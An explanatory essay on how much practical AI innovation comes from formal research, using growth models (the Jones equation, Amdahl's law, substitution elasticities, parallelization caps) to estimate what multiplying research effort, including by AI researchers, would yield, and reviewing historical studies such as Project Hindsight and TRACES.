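# How much practical AI innovation comes from formal research, and what more research would yield

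## What the question asks

Companies improve artificial intelligence (AI) by buying more computer chips, collecting more data, and employing people to research better ways to build and train AI systems. People who forecast AI often assume that this research sets the pace of progress. The simplest version of the assumption is that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the useful progress made in a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents a milder version. It argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, companies could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today, which would make progress much faster. Forethought allows for diminishing returns, and much of its argument concerns how steep they are.

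The simple assumption contains two claims: that formal research produces nearly all practical innovation in AI, and that its output rises in proportion to the effort put into it. Either can be false while the other is true. Suppose AI improves by 100 units in a year, with researchers contributing 60 and everyone else 40. If doubling the number of researchers doubled their output, and everyone else carried on as before, the next year would bring 160 units. If it raised their output by only half, the next year would bring 130, and a forecaster who expected 200 would have been wrong about both claims.

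Figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show that a large gain in reported productivity can accompany a much smaller gain in results. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the safety research organisation METR found that staff with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating the self-ratings as the speed of progress would therefore overstate it by a factor of about six. This is only a rough comparison, because the self-ratings come from informal polls and interviews and describe users of the newest model, while the benchmark figure covers a whole year.

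Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also includes a threshold with two conditions, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the plausible cause must be AI doing research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Applying this threshold requires measuring the pace of progress and judging what caused it.

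### Formal research and everything else

Formal research is organised work in universities, institutes and company laboratories whose stated aim is new knowledge or new techniques. It counts whether or not the results are published, so it includes methods that companies keep secret. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which researchers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train the model to give answers that people prefer. This turns a program that only continued internet text into a usable assistant.

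People not assigned to research also find improvements, through production engineering, deployment, everyday use, hobby projects or supply. For example, a shop might read through a month of failed customer chats and learn how to word its instructions to a model. Economists call this learning by doing when the improvement comes from producing or operating something, without a separate research effort.

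Practical AI innovation is a change that makes deployed AI systems more capable, cheaper or more useful. A paper, patent or citation may lead to such a change but is not one itself. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly qualifies, since Forethought describes it as mostly a gain in speed and cost at equal performance. ChatGPT is harder to assess. OpenAI adapted GPT-3.5 to conversation and gave it an easy interface. Forethought counts both steps as progress but concedes that it is hard to say how much the interface contributed. However, Forethought measures effort by counting human researchers. This leaves out interface designers and users who find better prompts, so researchers get the credit for whatever these people add to measured progress.

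Formal research is not always easy to separate from other sources of innovation. An engineer at an AI laboratory who finds a bug that has been spoiling a training run was looking for a fault, not for new knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) nonetheless counts similar work as research. The research tasks on which the company scores its autonomous agents include monitoring training runs and writing the code that serves finished models to users. By that definition, almost every technical employee is a researcher. A narrower rule would classify a repair by the engineer's assignment. It would count as formal research if the engineer was working on a project to develop new techniques, but not if the engineer was keeping a paid service running.

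Outsiders can seldom apply that rule. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the available estimates for AI companies cover employees in general, not just researchers. They ask the companies to report researchers and engineers separately. Until that happens, anyone who uses company headcounts in a study is making a choice about whether engineers count as researchers, usually without saying so.

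Another difficulty is that innovations made outside formal research can depend on it. Suppose a hobbyist reads a published paper on compressing AI models and works out in her spare time how to run a large model on an ordinary laptop. Because no one assigned her to do research, her innovation is classified as coming from another source, yet she could not have made it without the paper. The classification is based on who made the innovation, so it doesn't show how much credit the paper deserves.

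### What goes into AI progress

The inputs to AI progress are usually listed as compute, algorithms and data. Compute is processing power, which a developer can increase by spending more money or waiting for better chips. Enough extra compute can improve a model with little other change. Forethought describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was largely incoherent. Algorithms are the methods, which cover the model's structure, the training procedure, the prompts and the tools around the finished system. Data overlap with both, since using more text goes together with using more compute, and a better way of selecting text is a method. Customers also supply data for the next model when they correct the current one's mistakes, although no research budget pays for their time.

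Researchers act most directly on algorithms, and progress there is commonly measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2's basic text-prediction score fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But research also uses experimental compute, the processing power for testing ideas, as distinct from the final training of a released model. The same economists cite an estimate that it took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A laboratory that doubles its researchers without buying more chips therefore halves the experimental compute available to each of them.

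In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of AI progress with respect to the number of researchers were 0.5, one per cent more researchers, with the same chips and data, would make progress half a per cent faster. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5 as the number of researchers grew, doubling that number would make progress about 41 per cent faster. The assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers requires an elasticity of 1.

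*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) gives an intuitive reason to expect less than that. AI assistance speeds up only the research work and does not by itself bring in more chips or data, so it has to make research far more than twice as fast to double overall progress.

### Why a share is not a marginal return

The formal share is the fraction of practical innovation in some period that is due to formal research. It is an average over work already done, but a forecaster needs the marginal return, which is how much the next researcher, or the next thousand, will add. The two can differ greatly. No AI model would exist without electricity, yet a laboratory that already has all the current it can use gains nothing from a second power line. A research topic with three people on it may have contributed almost nothing so far, yet a fourth could add a lot.

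Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, show the difference between research's share of American productivity growth and the effect of adding more research. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 20 per cent of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988 to explicit research and development, around half to investment in equipment and other capital, and much of the remainder to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. For the effect of adding more research, Epoch AI suggests that the elasticity of economic output with respect to labour is 0.6, probably five times the elasticity with respect to research, which would therefore be about 0.12. It also derives a research elasticity of about 0.3 from a well-known study by Bloom and colleagues. That study credits research with all of the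 growth that additional labour and capital cannot explain, whereas Epoch AI credits it with half.

Much of the gap between 0.12 and 0.3 thus comes from a disagreement about the share of innovation that comes from research. An analyst who assumes that research produced all of it will infer a stronger response to research from the same history. The two claims are logically separate, but estimates of the response often assume an answer about the share.

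In one situation, a share of spending, rather than of credit, does equal a marginal response. Cunningham and colleagues reason that if another dollar of salaries bought a company more research than another dollar of chips, the company would move money into salaries until the advantage was gone. At that point, if doubling all the inputs would exactly double the research effort, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. On this reasoning, one per cent more researchers would add about a third of a per cent to research effort, the combined input of people, AI labour and experimental compute. This figure does not measure how much progress the added effort would bring. And if the company misjudges its spending, the budget reflects only what its managers believe about the returns.

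Another approach, which Cunningham and colleagues propose, is to ask those managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with both doubled. The answers would be opinions, but they would be about the quantity we want to know.

### Dividing the credit

Even the average share is hard to define, because innovations build on each other. Suppose the hobbyist's laptop version halves the cost of running the model. That saving needed both the paper and her work. Measuring each contribution by what would be lost without it therefore credits the whole saving to formal research and the whole saving again to tinkering, for a total of 200 per cent. Crediting only the last step gives formal research nothing, and an even split gives it half. Depending on the rule they use, two studies can report formal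 shares of 0 and 100 per cent from the same account of events.

Formal research can also depend on discoveries made in practice. Users may notice that a model does better at arithmetic when they tell it to write out its steps. A laboratory then tests the trick, works out when it helps, and trains the next model to do it without being asked. If techniques are credited according to their published papers, the laboratory will get the credit. The users' contribution is also hard to measure, because someone else might have found the trick a few months later. In that case, the users saved only those few months.

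A forecast depends on how these links behave when the amount of research changes. The invented example of 60 and 40 units held other people's output fixed while the number of researchers doubled. If hobbyists and engineers depend on published papers, more research will raise their output too, and the example understates the gain. If researchers depend on what users discover, a larger staff may run short of material, in which case the example overstates the gain. An accurate count of who invented what would not settle which of these is the case.

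### More, faster or better researchers

"Doubling research" can mean adding researchers or making them faster. Adding researchers helps most when a problem divides into pieces, though some will duplicate a colleague's work. Faster researchers have an advantage when each finding depends on the one before, but they still have to wait for their experiments. Forethought treats the fixed supply of compute and the months that a large training run can take as the two main obstacles to runaway progress, and replies that better algorithms also speed up experiments and training runs. Linch is less hopeful about raw speed, arguing that the atomic bomb would still have taken more than half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

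Better researchers choose more promising experiments and so get more out of the same chips. Past data contain little information about researcher quality, because a headcount gives the same weight to a beginner and to the inventor of a new method. AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI may arrive, has listed a quality-adjusted estimate of the AI field's size among its possible projects. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models the gain from more capable AI, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". In his model, this gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks.

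Applying evidence about human researchers to AI requires treating these kinds of increase as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues do this explicitly. They combine human researchers, AI labour and experimental compute into a single quantity of effort, so that they can use the record of human inputs to predict the effect of AI ones, though they acknowledge that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood. The obvious objection is that the record covers only people. It offers evidence about what twice as many researchers of ordinary human ability would do, but contains no example of a researcher so able that no number of ordinary ones could replace them.

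### Two gaps in an early review

*Returns to scale in research* (AI Impacts, 2016) was part of a project to model an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. It gathered eight studies of universities and countries and found that returns to scale varied with the level of comparison. "Returns to scale" refers to how output changes when all inputs, including staff and equipment, grow by the same proportion. Adding staff alone would be expected to raise output less.

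One of the two omissions listed in the review is new knowledge from outside universities and official research budgets, such as when a company learns by doing how to manage itself better. This omission matters for the claim that formal research produces nearly all innovation, because a study that covers only research departments and their publications cannot find innovations that came from anywhere else.

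The other omission was the path from research output to use. The studies counted papers, citations and patents, and AI Impacts warned against assuming that these correspond to knowledge or productivity. It distinguished two steps, from publications to added knowledge and from added knowledge to added productive capacity, and suggested that the economic returns to research or the value of patents might help assess them. The number of publications could double while deployed systems improved no faster than before. The step from papers to knowledge can also fail on its own. Physics World reports on a study of AI use in science that compared the topics of 10,000 papers, half of which used AI. The papers that used AI covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics and clustered more closely around the same problems.

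## What models imply when research effort is multiplied

No laboratory has suddenly multiplied its research effort by ten or a hundred, so the effect has to be estimated with models. The simplest models start from two numbers, the formal share s and the multiple k by which research effort grows. The same values of s and k can give very different answers, depending on how researchers' work combines with everyone else's.

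### Separate contributions and successive steps

Suppose researchers and other people make separate innovations. A laboratory finds a better training method while an operations team finds a cheaper way to serve customers, and total progress is the sum of the two. Multiplying research effort by k then multiplies the researchers' part by k^λ. The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter, the elasticity of the current rate of progress with respect to research effort. If λ is 1, ten times the effort brings ten times the output. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for instance because two teams make the same discovery. Everyone else's part stays as it was, so progress speeds up by a factor of

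s × k^λ + (1 − s).

With a formal share of 0.6 and ten times the effort, progress is 6.4 times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 2.3 times as fast if λ is 0.5. All these inputs are illustrative.

In the opposite case, every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other. Say researchers spend six months developing a method and engineers then spend four months getting it to run reliably in a product. If ten times the effort cuts the research to 0.6 months, the advance arrives after 4.6 months instead of ten, which is about 2.2 times as fast. In general, the speed-up is

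1 / (s/k + 1 − s).

The engineers' four months remain however large k becomes, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − s), or 2.5 in this example. Duplicated research would further reduce the speed-up from a given increase in effort. At a λ of 0.5, tenfold effort would shorten the research only to 1.9 months, for an overall speed-up of 1.7.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. If AI made 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, the whole process would run about 65 per cent faster, and infinitely powerful AI would raise that only to 67 per cent. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks' proportions stay fixed.

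For a formal share of 0.6, the speed-ups compare as follows:

| Research effort multiplied by | Contributions add up, λ = 1 | Contributions add up, λ = 0.5 | Steps in sequence, no duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 60.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 600.4 | 19.4 | 2.5 |

When research effort doubles, the three assumptions give fairly similar results, which diverge only as the multiple grows. For a tenfold increase, two of them give almost the same speed-up, 2.3 and 2.2, although duplicated work causes the loss in the first and waiting for engineers causes it in the second. Observing a speed-up of about 2.2 would therefore not reveal the cause, yet the next tenfold increase would nearly triple progress if the cause were duplicated work and add 13 per cent if it were waiting for engineers.

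The letter s also means something different in each formula. When contributions add up, it is the share of innovations that come from research, which a historian could try to count. When the steps follow each other, it is the share of the time that research takes. In the ten-month example, research took only 60 per cent of the time, but a count of innovations might credit researchers with all the advances, because every one needed them. Real AI development mixes the two cases. A trick that a user discovers while typing can improve results the same day, while a new model structure doesn't help customers until engineers have made it run.

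### The Jones law of motion

Both formulas describe the moment when effort rises. To follow progress over the years after that, most forecasters use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. The equation is

rate of progress = δ × E^λ × A^(1 − β).

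E is research effort, A is the level of technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. As before, λ describes duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data for a given computing budget. Nobody can make either discovery again, so the next gain of the same size takes more work.

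Technology appears on the right-hand side because past discoveries help researchers make new ones, for example by providing better tools. If β were zero, this help would be strong enough for a constant staff to keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Each doubling of technology cuts that rate by 29 per cent if β is 0.5, and by half if β is 1. If β is above 1, a constant staff also makes less absolute progress each year, just as fishermen catch less when few fish are left in a pond.

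Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of technology = δ × E^λ × A^(−β).

This rate stays constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The ratio of technology's growth rate to effort's is therefore λ/β, which economists call the return to research, r. If r is 2, technology doubles twice each time effort doubles, whereas if r is 0.5, effort has to double twice for technology to double once.

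Tadepalli also derives the level of technology by adding up progress over time. A^β grows with the sum of all past values of E^λ, which is cumulative research effort after the losses from duplication. If effort had been twice as large throughout, this sum would be 2^λ times as large. Once the starting level no longer matters much, technology would therefore be 2^(λ/β), or 2^r, times as high, so r is the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles.

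### The immediate and the lasting effect

The immediate effect of doubling research effort depends only on λ, while the eventual effect depends on r. For example, suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and a field's research effort doubles every year. Its technology then also doubles every year. One January, the field gets twice as many researchers as it would otherwise have had, and its staff keeps doubling every year after that.

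Progress immediately becomes 41 per cent faster. But the larger staff uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speed advantage shrinks to 26 per cent after one year and about 5 per cent after five. The level of technology remains higher than it would have been, by 26 per cent after one year, 80 per cent after five, and eventually 100 per cent. This final gain equals a one-year lead in a field whose technology doubles every year.

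If staff would have doubled each year anyway, doubling it now would eventually give a lead of one year for any values of λ and β, because it brings in next year's researchers a year early. A tenfold increase brings in the staff of 3.3 years later. A one-off increase therefore has limited value in a fast-growing field. In a field whose staff had stopped growing, the same increase would gain more and more time, because the field would never otherwise have reached the larger staff.

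Different pairs of λ and β can give the same r. If both are 1 instead of 0.5, r is still 1 and doubling the number of researchers has the same eventual effect, but the immediate gain is 100 per cent instead of 41 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r, the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method is valid when progress has been steady, but they expect it to fail if AI's contribution to research makes growth unsteady. It also can't be used to estimate λ and β separately. Published estimates of r for software lie on both sides of 1, and even a forecaster who knew r exactly wouldn't know how much faster progress would be in the month after a tenfold increase in effort.

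### Why a return of 1 is a threshold

The threshold r = 1 is important if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the situation Epoch AI analyses. It has no special significance for human researchers. When AI systems do the research, a twofold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to technology. Substituting A for E in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β).

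If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, it takes about 7 per cent less. If the first doubling takes six months, an infinite number of doublings would take about seven and a half years in total. No real technology can double for ever, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, but it does describe a period of accelerating progress. With a λ of 0.4 and the same β, each doubling would take 7 per cent longer than the last, and progress would slow down even though AI was doing all the work.

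Epoch AI warns that this version of the model overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments matter. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it may not reduce the computing power their experiments need.

### Researchers, chips and tasks

In the Jones equation, effort is a single number, so enough ordinary researchers can always replace an exceptional one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, or that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Similarly, researchers can't fully replace chips, since a thousand researchers with no computers could not run a training experiment.

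Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore replace the single number with a combination of research compute and cognitive labour. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one can make up for the other. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to salaries, and a cost-minimising laboratory responds by raising its ratio of chips to researchers by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. At 1 or above, increasing one input can raise output without limit while the other stays fixed. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output. The parameter λ stays outside the combination, because a laboratory that doubled both its chips and its staff would avoid a shortage of either, but its teams could still duplicate each other's work.

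A comparison of averages, adapted from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows why the elasticity matters. If two inputs both equal 1, their average is also 1. When one input is multiplied by a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000. The geometric mean, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1, rises to 1,000. The harmonic mean, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, rises to just under 2 and can't exceed 2 however much the larger input grows. Amdahl's law is based on the harmonic mean, so it implies a strong bottleneck.

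In the same paper, Benjamin Jones divides research into many tasks, from thinking of a question to running equipment and writing up the results. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do some of them. He uses a parameter θ (theta) for the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks, where a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In most of his examples, machines account for a third of research spending, because labour's share is around two thirds in official statistics.

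That third is enough to estimate the effect of a small improvement in machines. If machines become one per cent more productive, progress speeds up by a third of a per cent. The rule overestimates the effect of large improvements because, as machines get better, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on them and a larger share on people. At a θ of −1, machines that became a hundred times as productive at their present tasks would roughly double the speed of progress, and infinitely productive machines would multiply it by 2.25.

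The figure of 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. If the laboratory kept dividing its budget as before, the ceiling would be 1.5, as in the formula for successive steps with a share of one third. But the laboratory no longer needs to pay for the machine tasks, so it can spend that third on salaries and employ 50 per cent more people, which speeds up the remaining tasks by another factor of 1.5. The same reallocation would raise the ceiling of 2.5 in the first example to 6.25, if research there accounted for 60 per cent of spending and the saved money could speed up the engineers' part. A bottleneck is therefore less severe than Amdahl's law suggests when it consists of people whom a company could hire, but the original ceiling applies when it is a waiting time that money cannot shorten.

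The machine budget also includes microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI performs only half of the tasks in that budget, Benjamin Jones calculates that infinite machine intelligence would speed up progress by 44 per cent. Both the human tasks and the equipment that AI cannot improve would then limit progress.

Taking over more human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress could become at most four times as fast, and if it took over 90 per cent, the limit would be 225 times. No level of machine intelligence could make progress ten times as fast until AI did about half of the human tasks. To reach that speed with AI doing 60 per cent of them, machines would need to be about a hundred times as productive as they are now, and with 80 per cent, about ten times. These last figures assume that machines already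 perform half of all research tasks, and all of them describe the initial speed-up, before ideas get harder to find.

The case for strong bottlenecks draws on experience with earlier tools. Benjamin Jones points out that a computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, greatly improved one important task in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much. But these tools are good at narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about a system that could do most of what a researcher does. In Jones's own model, such a system produces very large gains. He expects the largest effects in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is almost the only task, and smaller ones in fields that depend on experiments.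 AI research is software design that also needs experiments, so it does not fit neatly in either group.

Bottlenecks within research also compound with those outside it. Suppose AI makes formal research 2.25 times as productive, and the formal share is 0.6. Innovation as a whole then goes 1.75 times as fast if contributions add up, but only 1.5 times as fast if the steps come in sequence. Benjamin Jones describes a similar "double bottleneck" between individual fields and the whole economy, where the slowest fields largely determine overall growth.

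### Whether bottlenecks stop a feedback loop

A fixed bottleneck eventually stops any acceleration, but automation can remove bottlenecks as it progresses. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, they fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The feedback loops in their model include the wider economy, where higher output pays for further research.

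Tadepalli considers only software progress, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and finds that the share of research tasks AI can perform and the amount of work each chip does on those tasks have to improve together. If only the work per chip rises, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only the share of tasks rises, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, until it makes sense for people to take back some of them. The slower of the two improvements determines whether progress keeps accelerating. His model leaves out experimental compute, so even fast improvement in both would not rule out a shortage of chips for experiments.

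The same problem can appear inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an AI system that needs two processes, of which AI researchers can improve only one. If each process uses half the computing power, reducing one's use to almost nothing roughly halves the total, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other. Code may also be close to its limit. If it already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. AI assistance may therefore cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then slows once the easy improvements have been made.

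### How far research can be divided

The Jones equation sets no upper limit on how fast research can go at any given time. With a λ of 0.5, a million times the effort makes research a thousand times faster. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit. He gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers are trying to lower production costs. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds. A good computer simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, but until they have one, adding engineers cannot shorten this sequence.

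Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining work "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can put to use. He cites as an example Anthropic's teams of AI agents, which let one project use more computing power at the same time.

Duplication, represented by a λ below 1, still allows each further doubling of effort to bring the same percentage gain, whereas this cap stops any further gain once effort reaches the limit. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a field could use at most four times its present effort. Multiplying effort by either four or a thousand would then double the rate of research. With a formal share of 0.6 and contributions that add up, the total speed-up would stop at 1.6, instead of rising to 2.3 at ten times the present effort and 19.4 at a thousand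 times. Data from years in which effort stayed below the cap would not reveal it. Trammell believes that a lack of researchers and equipment has usually been the tighter limit, which makes it harder to learn from history where the cap lies.

What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the cap rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the technology for dividing work improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the cap never matters, and the usual models are right.
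- If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there will be no runaway progress on fixed inputs in Trammell's model either. If they have improved faster, the outcome also depends on the cap, which researchers have barely studied.

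One reply is that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new employee needs years of education and then time to learn what colleagues are doing, whereas a new copy of an AI system can start with everything the existing copies know. Copies can also exchange code and records of experiments directly. Trammell accepts this and expects that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the cap a great deal in one step. But he argues that the increase would still be finite, so a population of AI researchers that keeps growing will eventually reach the new cap.

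A disadvantage of identical copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this a severe limitation of current AI systems, but thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He also notes that automation could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI systems could develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and they would presumably not leave to found competing companies.

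Trammell suggests locating the cap by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because ideas also get harder to find as work continues, and in a longer experiment researchers could mistake that effect for a failure to divide the work. The results would show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat what others have done, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

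### More researchers or faster ones

In the Jones equation, E rises a hundredfold whether there are a hundred times as many researchers or each researcher works a hundred times faster. With a λ of 0.5, progress speeds up tenfold in either case. But if everything in a laboratory ran a hundred times faster, including its experiments, progress would be a hundred times as fast. Duplication would not increase, since each researcher would know the same earlier results as before. A λ estimated from growing headcounts therefore understates the gain from pure speed.

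Faster thinking does not make experiments finish sooner. Suppose a project consists of ten rounds, and in each round a researcher plans and codes for four weeks and then waits one week for an experiment. The project takes 50 weeks. A researcher who thought and typed a hundred times faster would finish it in 10.4 weeks, about 4.8 times as fast. Even with infinite speed, the project would take ten weeks. The fast researcher could do almost two years' worth of thinking during each week of waiting, and so might need fewer rounds.

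A hundred researchers at normal speed could instead test a hundred ideas in each round and continue with the best. But if each round builds on the last and they cannot divide the coding, the ten rounds still take 50 weeks. How much they gain depends on how much the ideas differ in value. If the values follow a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, a larger group gains much more because it is more likely to find one.

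The hundred researchers need a hundred experiments per round, and on the original chips they would have to make each one much smaller or wait their turn. The fast researcher completes nearly five times as many rounds per year and so also needs more experimental compute, though far less than the large group. Buying more chips allows more experiments but doesn't necessarily make any one of them shorter, because some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. Trammell concludes that more compute lets a laboratory run more sequences side by side, while only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each sequence.

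Researchers also can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion internal settings, each of which can take only two values. The number of possible versions is 2 to the power of ten trillion, and storing them all would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. No matter how many researchers there are or how fast they work, they have to choose which versions to try, and they choose better after seeing the results of earlier attempts.

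## Where innovations in other industries came from

The formal share of 0.6 in the examples above was invented. Most real estimates come from other industries, where people have tried since the 1960s to find out how much innovation starts in research. Some traced finished products back to the ideas behind them. Others asked companies where their innovations came from, or studied how costs fell inside factories. Their answers differ enormously, mainly because they counted different things.

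### Tracing products back to their origins

By the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the Second World War, and it wanted to know what the money had produced. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covered 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Minuteman missile, a torpedo, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers compared these systems with the equipment they replaced, looked for science or technology that the older equipment had not used, and interviewed people until they found who had thought of each idea. They counted each new idea, together with the work of testing it, as one event. They documented 710 events and classified 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science.

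Formal research accounted for more than the 9 per cent credited to science, because much of the technology work was also organised research aimed at new techniques. A technology event could be the development of a new material, or the first demonstration that a component could do a particular job. Early in the period, 51 per cent of the new technology came from the military's own laboratories, 42 per cent from industry and 7 per cent from universities. An event had to be a new idea with a first test of whether it would work, so the teams were unlikely to record the small adjustments that workers make on a production line. Their data divide the credit between science and technology, but cannot show how much innovation came from sources other than research.

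The low figure for science also depends on how far back the teams searched. They traced each technology back to the design of the predecessor system, or to about 1945 if that system had not used the technology. For science they accepted some events from as early as 1935. Radar depends on Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, for example, but these date from the nineteenth century and so could not count as events. Fewer than 16 per cent of the technology events built on science from after 1935. The rest drew on nineteenth-century theory or on trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation.

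Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, still considered basic science useful. Engineers had learned the older science at university or looked it up in handbooks, and he thought both were important ways for basic research to be put to use. New research by scientists working on an assigned problem was used in weapons about nine years later, but some results of research done purely for knowledge took 20 years or more. A search that goes back only about 20 years will miss many of these.

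The teams gave every event the same weight, which understates science's share if the most valuable advances come disproportionately from science. Isenson's report defends equal weighting with the example of the transistor, which would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had stayed large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. Since the computer needed all of these advances, the report considers them equally valuable. But a necessary advance can still be easy to replace. If one team had failed to find a better capacitor, another might have found one a year later, while the transistor had no obvious substitute and went into electronics of every kind.

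Hindsight also hints at how much research further progress takes. Five to seven events were enough to produce a much lighter howitzer with about 40 per cent more range, while a somewhat comparable improvement from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50. Isenson concluded that the more sophisticated a system already is, the more new knowledge a useful improvement requires. This fits the idea that a technology gets harder to improve as it advances, although a missile also has many more parts to improve than a howitzer.

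The Defense Department also wanted the project to produce an index of the value that each dollar of research had added to weapons, but the researchers never managed to construct one. Over 80 per cent of the advances were used in more than one weapon system, so their costs had to be divided among those systems. The advances in a weapon also improved one another, so it was unclear how to divide the benefit among them. Isenson thought these problems counted against any simple or linear relationship between the cost of research and its value.

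He nonetheless suggested, as one possible conclusion, that spending on mathematics and physical science should be about 10 per cent of spending on weapons technology. The median science event had cost about $60,000 and the median technology event about $45,000. His suggestion treats the average share as if it were a marginal return. It also ignores the cost of research that was never used in a weapon, because the teams studied only ideas that had been used.

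Scientists criticised the study while it was still under way. According to the Physics Today article *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, federal officials doubted that the study had any direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency set up to support basic research, replied with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The report traced five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in early computer memory, and matrix isolation, a method of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. It concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, meaning work done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its use.

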